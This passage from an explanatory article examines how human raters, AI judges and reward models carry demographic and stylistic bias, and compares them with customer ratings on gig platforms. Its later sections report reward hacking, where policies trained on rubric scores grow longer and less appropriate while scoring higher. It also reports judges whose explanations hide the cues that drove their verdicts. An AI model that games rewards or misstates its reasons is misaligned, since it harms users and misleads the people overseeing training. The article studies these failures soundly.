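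The formula uses the starting model as its standard, so it doesn't require knowing the size of the gap. That is sensible if the aim is to stop training from making the bias worse. But if the starting model portrays 80% of surgeons as men, the penalty will keep the share at 80%.

The correction also depends on detecting the trait reliably. If a detector missed a fifth of the stories about male surgeons, the penalty of 0.08 would leave 55% of stories with a male surgeon after training, instead of 50%. The missed stories would grow from 20% to 36% of the stories about male surgeons, because they escape the penalty. With the same detector, a bias of 0.30 and a matching penalty, the share of male surgeons would reach 83%, not far below the 95% it would reach without a penalty.

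A detector could probably identify a surgeon's gender well, but dialect is harder. To detect sycophancy, the developer has to recognize both that the user believes something false and that the answer endorses it, sometimes only by implication. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy, but they haven't tested their own penalty or measured how much it reduces quality.

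### When do choices reveal a bias?

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that some biases cannot be detected from a rater's choices, however many a developer observes. They model a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from experience which ones work. An observer, such as an AI assistant, sees the choices but not how well they turned out.

Suppose a biased user sees a good outcome as good with probability $u$ and a bad outcome as good with probability $v$. If an option really succeeds with probability $\mu$, the user experiences a success rate of

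$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

With $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0$, an option that succeeds 80% of the time seems to the user to succeed 72% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really does succeed 72% of the time would behave in exactly the same way, so no one can tell the two users apart, however long they watch. In simulations, the researchers' classifiers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The platform has the same problem, because a low rating can come from a harsh rater or from poor work.

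Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model, a user who is confident in an option tends to see its failures as successes. The observer can detect this by making the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer needed 16 rounds to distinguish the two types well when it also forced the user to keep choosing the option, and 27 when the user chose freely.

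Forced failures don't reveal a bias when $v = 0$, because the biased user then sees failures as clearly as anyone else. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could identify confirmation bias. They also acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and argue that systems should never fabricate outcomes. Their users were simulated, so the number of rounds may be quite different for real people.

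Knowing the true outcomes is a better solution. In the same simulations, an observer who could see them learned which users were biased. The studies of doctors and restaurant servers used independent measures of quality for this purpose, and developers can use matched answers to check annotators. If two answers differ only in dialect and an annotator keeps choosing the standard English one, the developer knows that quality doesn't explain the choice. The developer only has to add some of these comparisons to the annotator's usual work, without deceiving anyone about outcomes.

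### What each field can see

Bias is much easier to measure in a reward model than in customers' star ratings. A developer can change one feature of an answer, see within seconds whether the model's score changes, and repeat the test after every round of training. A platform can't run the same test on its customers, because it can't send the same plumber to the same customer twice, once as a White man and once as a Black man.

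Outsiders can study customer ratings more easily than chatbot training. Hannák and colleagues could study TaskRabbit and Fiverr without the companies' help because workers' photos and ratings were public. Developers of commercial chatbots seldom disclose who their raters are, and they usually keep the labels and reward model private. Researchers can reword questions and compare the chatbot's answers, but they can't trace a difference in the answers to the raters.

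## Do AI judges remove the bias of human raters?

If raters' prejudices end up in the labels, a developer could replace the raters with an AI judge. The developer can then train a reward model on the judge's choices or use the judge's score directly as the reward.

When the judge supplies the reward directly, developers often give it a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, the judge marks each criterion $k$ as met ($s_k = 1$) or not met ($s_k = 0$), and each criterion has a weight $w_k$:

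$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose someone asks about a headache, and the rubric gives three points for listing warning signs, two for saying when to see a doctor, and one for explaining likely causes. An answer that leaves out only the causes earns 5/6, or 0.83.

### What a developer gains

A rubric puts the criteria in writing, so a developer can at least check that none of them rewards standard English for its own sake. AI judges are also cheap enough to test thoroughly. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent 15,195 prompts to each of 15 judges. At the prices they measured, judging all the prompts costs about $110 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 60 cents with Jev, a "typed decision model" that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. At a dollar per label, the low end of Lambert's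 estimate, human labels would cost over $15,000.

The judges were fairly consistent too. When Lukassen and colleagues repeated a prompt, the five language models from 2026 gave the same verdict 91% to 98% of the time, and most of the typed decision models almost always did.

An AI judge doesn't get tired or feel guilty about a worker's income. But it learned from human writing, and often from human preference labels, so it may have picked up people's prejudices before the developer wrote any criteria.

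### Do judges react to identity or to writing style?

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges by adding a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the better of two answers, then counted how often a judge that had originally chosen correctly switched to the worse answer. When the added sentence stated a race, general-purpose language models switched in 13% to 30% of cases, and reward models in 18% to 55%. This suggests that replacing a reward model with a general-purpose judge would reduce the problem but not remove it.

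However, the researchers didn't test a harmless sentence for comparison. A judge could reasonably mark down an answer about square roots that begins "I am black." because it is an odd way to begin. Lukassen and colleagues told judges that the assistant behind one answer was, for example, a refugee or a woman, and used a note about a software engineer as a control. With the typical typed decision model, notes about demographic groups changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond those that change on repetition, and the note about a software engineer changed about 4. So these judges seem to have reacted to the presence of a note, whoever it described.

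*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that gender and ethnicity labels had little consistent effect on verdicts. Labels for the author's age had a strong effect, yet the judges' explanations almost never mentioned age. A developer therefore can't rule out bias by reading a judge's explanations.

Most text doesn't state who wrote it, and judges respond more clearly to how people write. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, compared emails by learners of Japanese, such as requests for a recommendation letter, with versions rewritten by native speakers. They asked 1,536 native speakers to read one email each and rate its writer on a five-point scale. Six AI judges rated the same emails, with no information about the writers. The table shows how many points lower the learners scored.

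| Rating of the writer | Human raters | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent and clear | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Intelligent, competent and educated | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Approachable, trustworthy and considerate | 0.49 | about 0.22 |

Learners do write less fluently, so the gap in fluency scores isn't evidence of prejudice. The gaps in intelligence and warmth are more worrying, because someone's grammar in a second language reveals little about either. All six AI judges also penalized learners on both, though usually less than people did. They also scored learners differently depending on their first language, while people didn't do so to a significant extent. Some of the gap in warmth could be fair, because the native speakers may have made the emails more polite as well as more fluent.

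The direction of such a bias can be hard to predict. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested a model on essays from TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. Within each official proficiency band, the model gave higher scores to native speakers of European languages than to native speakers of East Asian languages. Essays in the same band can differ in quality, so bias may not explain the whole gap. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared scores for the same content in different languages and found gaps of 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while French, Italian and Spanish were near the bottom.

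Showing a judge two texts side by side, the usual format for preference labels, may increase the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three language models rated 2,019 tweets in African American English and their standard English versions for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the standard versions more favourably even when they saw each tweet separately, and the gap generally grew when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%.

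This fits the idea that comparing two texts exposes bias when they otherwise differ little. But other Llama models tested didn't consistently show the increase, and rating a tweet's intelligence is different from choosing the more helpful answer.

### Whose views does an AI judge reproduce?

When groups of people disagree, an AI judge may agree more with some groups than with others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 annotators who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. It measured the probabilities each model gave to the five possible ratings against how ratings were distributed within each group.

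The models matched White and college-educated annotators best, and matched men and women about equally well. Among models trained to follow instructions, the match was on average 0.047 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is equivalent to moving about 19% of a model's probability by one step on the rating scale.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't solve the problem. On average, it moved models' answers closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, so a developer who wants to know what Black annotators find offensive still has to ask them. The instruction can also hide disagreement within a group. Four women's ratings of one Reddit comment about abortion laws ranged from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", but Llama 70B, when told to answer as a woman, put 84% of its probability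 on "not offensive at all".

A pool of human annotators usually includes some who disagree with the majority. If every label comes from one AI judge, that judge's bias affects all of them, and extra votes from the same judge add little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between votes from the same judge. At a correlation of 0.7, the earlier formula for clustered raters makes a hundred votes equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones.

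Mixing different kinds of judge may not help much either. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues changed the verdicts of language models and typed decision models on largely the same prompts.

### New biases replace old ones

In recent language models, developers have nearly removed the well-known tendency to favour an answer because of its position. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the two judges from 2024 changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. None of the five language models from 2026 exceeded chance by more than 6. But all eight typed decision models had this bias, even though several are fine-tuned versions of recent language models. A developer can correct it by asking about each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of queries.

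Length bias in AI judges has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored padded answers higher, while all five newer language models scored them lower, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. A developer who still subtracts points for length to correct for older judges could now be penalising long answers twice.

Formatting can sway AI judges too. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges almost always preferred answers with headings, bullets and bold text, far more often than people did. The human preferences came from only two people judging 30 pairs of answers.

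AI judges may also favour AI writing. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers gave AI-written research papers higher scores than matched human-written papers. In the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, human experts chose the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33% of the time. These pairs probably exaggerate the disagreement between AI and human reviewers, because some of the large gaps will have been due to chance. This bias should matter less in RLHF, where a model usually writes both answers.

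### Do AI judges inflate their scores?

AI judges often give generous scores when they rate one thing at a time. Across 1,441 conference papers, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave an average score of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from people. The difference was smaller for papers that people had rated highly.

Generous scores can also be uninformative. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. The gap was 0.87 points for GPT-5 and almost zero for Llama and Qwen. That comparison favours people, because conferences use human scores to decide which papers to accept. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) avoids this problem by using one human review to sort papers by quality and comparing AI reviews with the remaining human ones. The AI scores were still higher than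 the human scores at every level of quality, and barely rose with quality.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found a similar problem when AI judges checked feedback on students' computer programs. The judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. If half of the feedback were invalid, such a judge would approve more than 85% of all the feedback.

Other judges are harsh. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, eleven models scored the essays lower on average than people had, and the models' averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Yet all 12 models' scores correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by correlation alone would not notice how harsh it was.

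AI judges therefore have no general tendency to be lenient. Leniency also differs from inflation, which is a gradual change. An AI judge's standards are more likely to change suddenly, when a company updates the model. Sunkavalli found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, while moving to a newer version of Amazon's Nova Lite raised it by 125.

Mixing scores from before and after an update would therefore distort a reward model in the same way as mixing users' ratings from different years. A simple check is to have both versions score the same essays. With 20 essays, the check would usually detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied.

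Asking an AI judge to compare answers avoids most of this trouble, as it does with human raters. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also found comparisons more reliable than scores for single answers, provided the developer balances the order in which the judge sees the answers.

### What happens when a policy trains against a judge?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model to give medical advice, using an AI judge's rubric scores as the reward. The answers' coverage of the rubric rose by five points, but their appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half of its starting level, and they became four times as long. Judges from two other model families compared the answers without a rubric and preferred the untrained model's, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them.

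The headache rubric has the same weakness. A policy can add pages of text to earn the last point for explaining causes, and the rubric doesn't penalise length. A stronger judge doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even strong judges favoured a trained model when they used the rubric but the original model when they judged overall quality. The rubric left out faults such as irrelevance and factual errors. Explicit criteria make a judge easier to inspect, but a policy trained on them can get worse at anything the developer forgot to list.

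A rising training score is therefore poor evidence of progress. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that the score is bound to rise, because training optimises it. *Rubric Dropout* compares the training score with that of a stronger judge from a different model family and treats a widening gap as a warning. The comparison can reveal a weakness in the training judge, but not a bias that both judges share. If both slightly prefer stories about male surgeons, both scores can rise as the policy writes more of them.

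### When a test can replace the rater

Some tasks need no judge. A program passes or fails its tests, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. Training on such outcomes is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as a separate training stage from RLHF.

Bias in a verifiable reward also has a different cause. Shapira and colleagues argue that when a reward learned from preferences favours a trait, it reflects the feedback people gave, but when a verifier does so, its test was specified wrongly. The developer can correct the test without deciding whose preferences should count.

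Tests still don't guarantee equal treatment. A coding model might solve fewer problems when users describe them in African American English. Tests would reveal this only if the developer included such descriptions, and training would correct it only if the training data included them too. Code that passes the tests can also be hard to read or come with a condescending explanation.

Many other requests have no objective test. Medical references can be used to check the safe dose of a drug, but not how best to explain a diagnosis to a frightened patient or whether a condolence letter is warm enough. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Dialect or a user's gender can easily influence how a rater judges style. Verifiable rewards therefore make training depend less on raters, but they don't cover the part that is probably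 most exposed to demographic bias.

### Can platforms measure performance without ratings?

Platforms can check some outcomes too, as Instacart does with accuracy and timeliness. Booking records show whether a plumber had to return to a job, and location data shows when a courier arrived, which a customer's prejudice can't change.

Repeat bookings are less objective than they look because they depend on customers' choices. Suppose 60% of customers rehire a White plumber and 56% rehire an equally good Black plumber, because some feel less comfortable with the Black plumber. A platform that ranked plumbers by repeat bookings would preserve that prejudice even if every customer gave both plumbers five stars. Tips and complaints have the same weakness. On the home-services platform, almost equal shares of customers said they would use White and non-White contractors again, but this doesn't show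 that they rebooked both groups at similar rates.

Objective measures can be unfair for other reasons. Couriers who work in heavy traffic will be late more often, so the platform should compare couriers on similar routes. Objective measures also miss parts of a service, such as a doctor's bedside manner. If a platform pays only for speed, couriers have a reason to leave parcels in the rain. Similarly, training a policy with a rubric that ignores length can lead it to write too much.

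Objective measures can also help a platform estimate how much of a rating gap is due to bias. But they can't account for differences they don't record, such as whether a plumber cleaned up afterwards.
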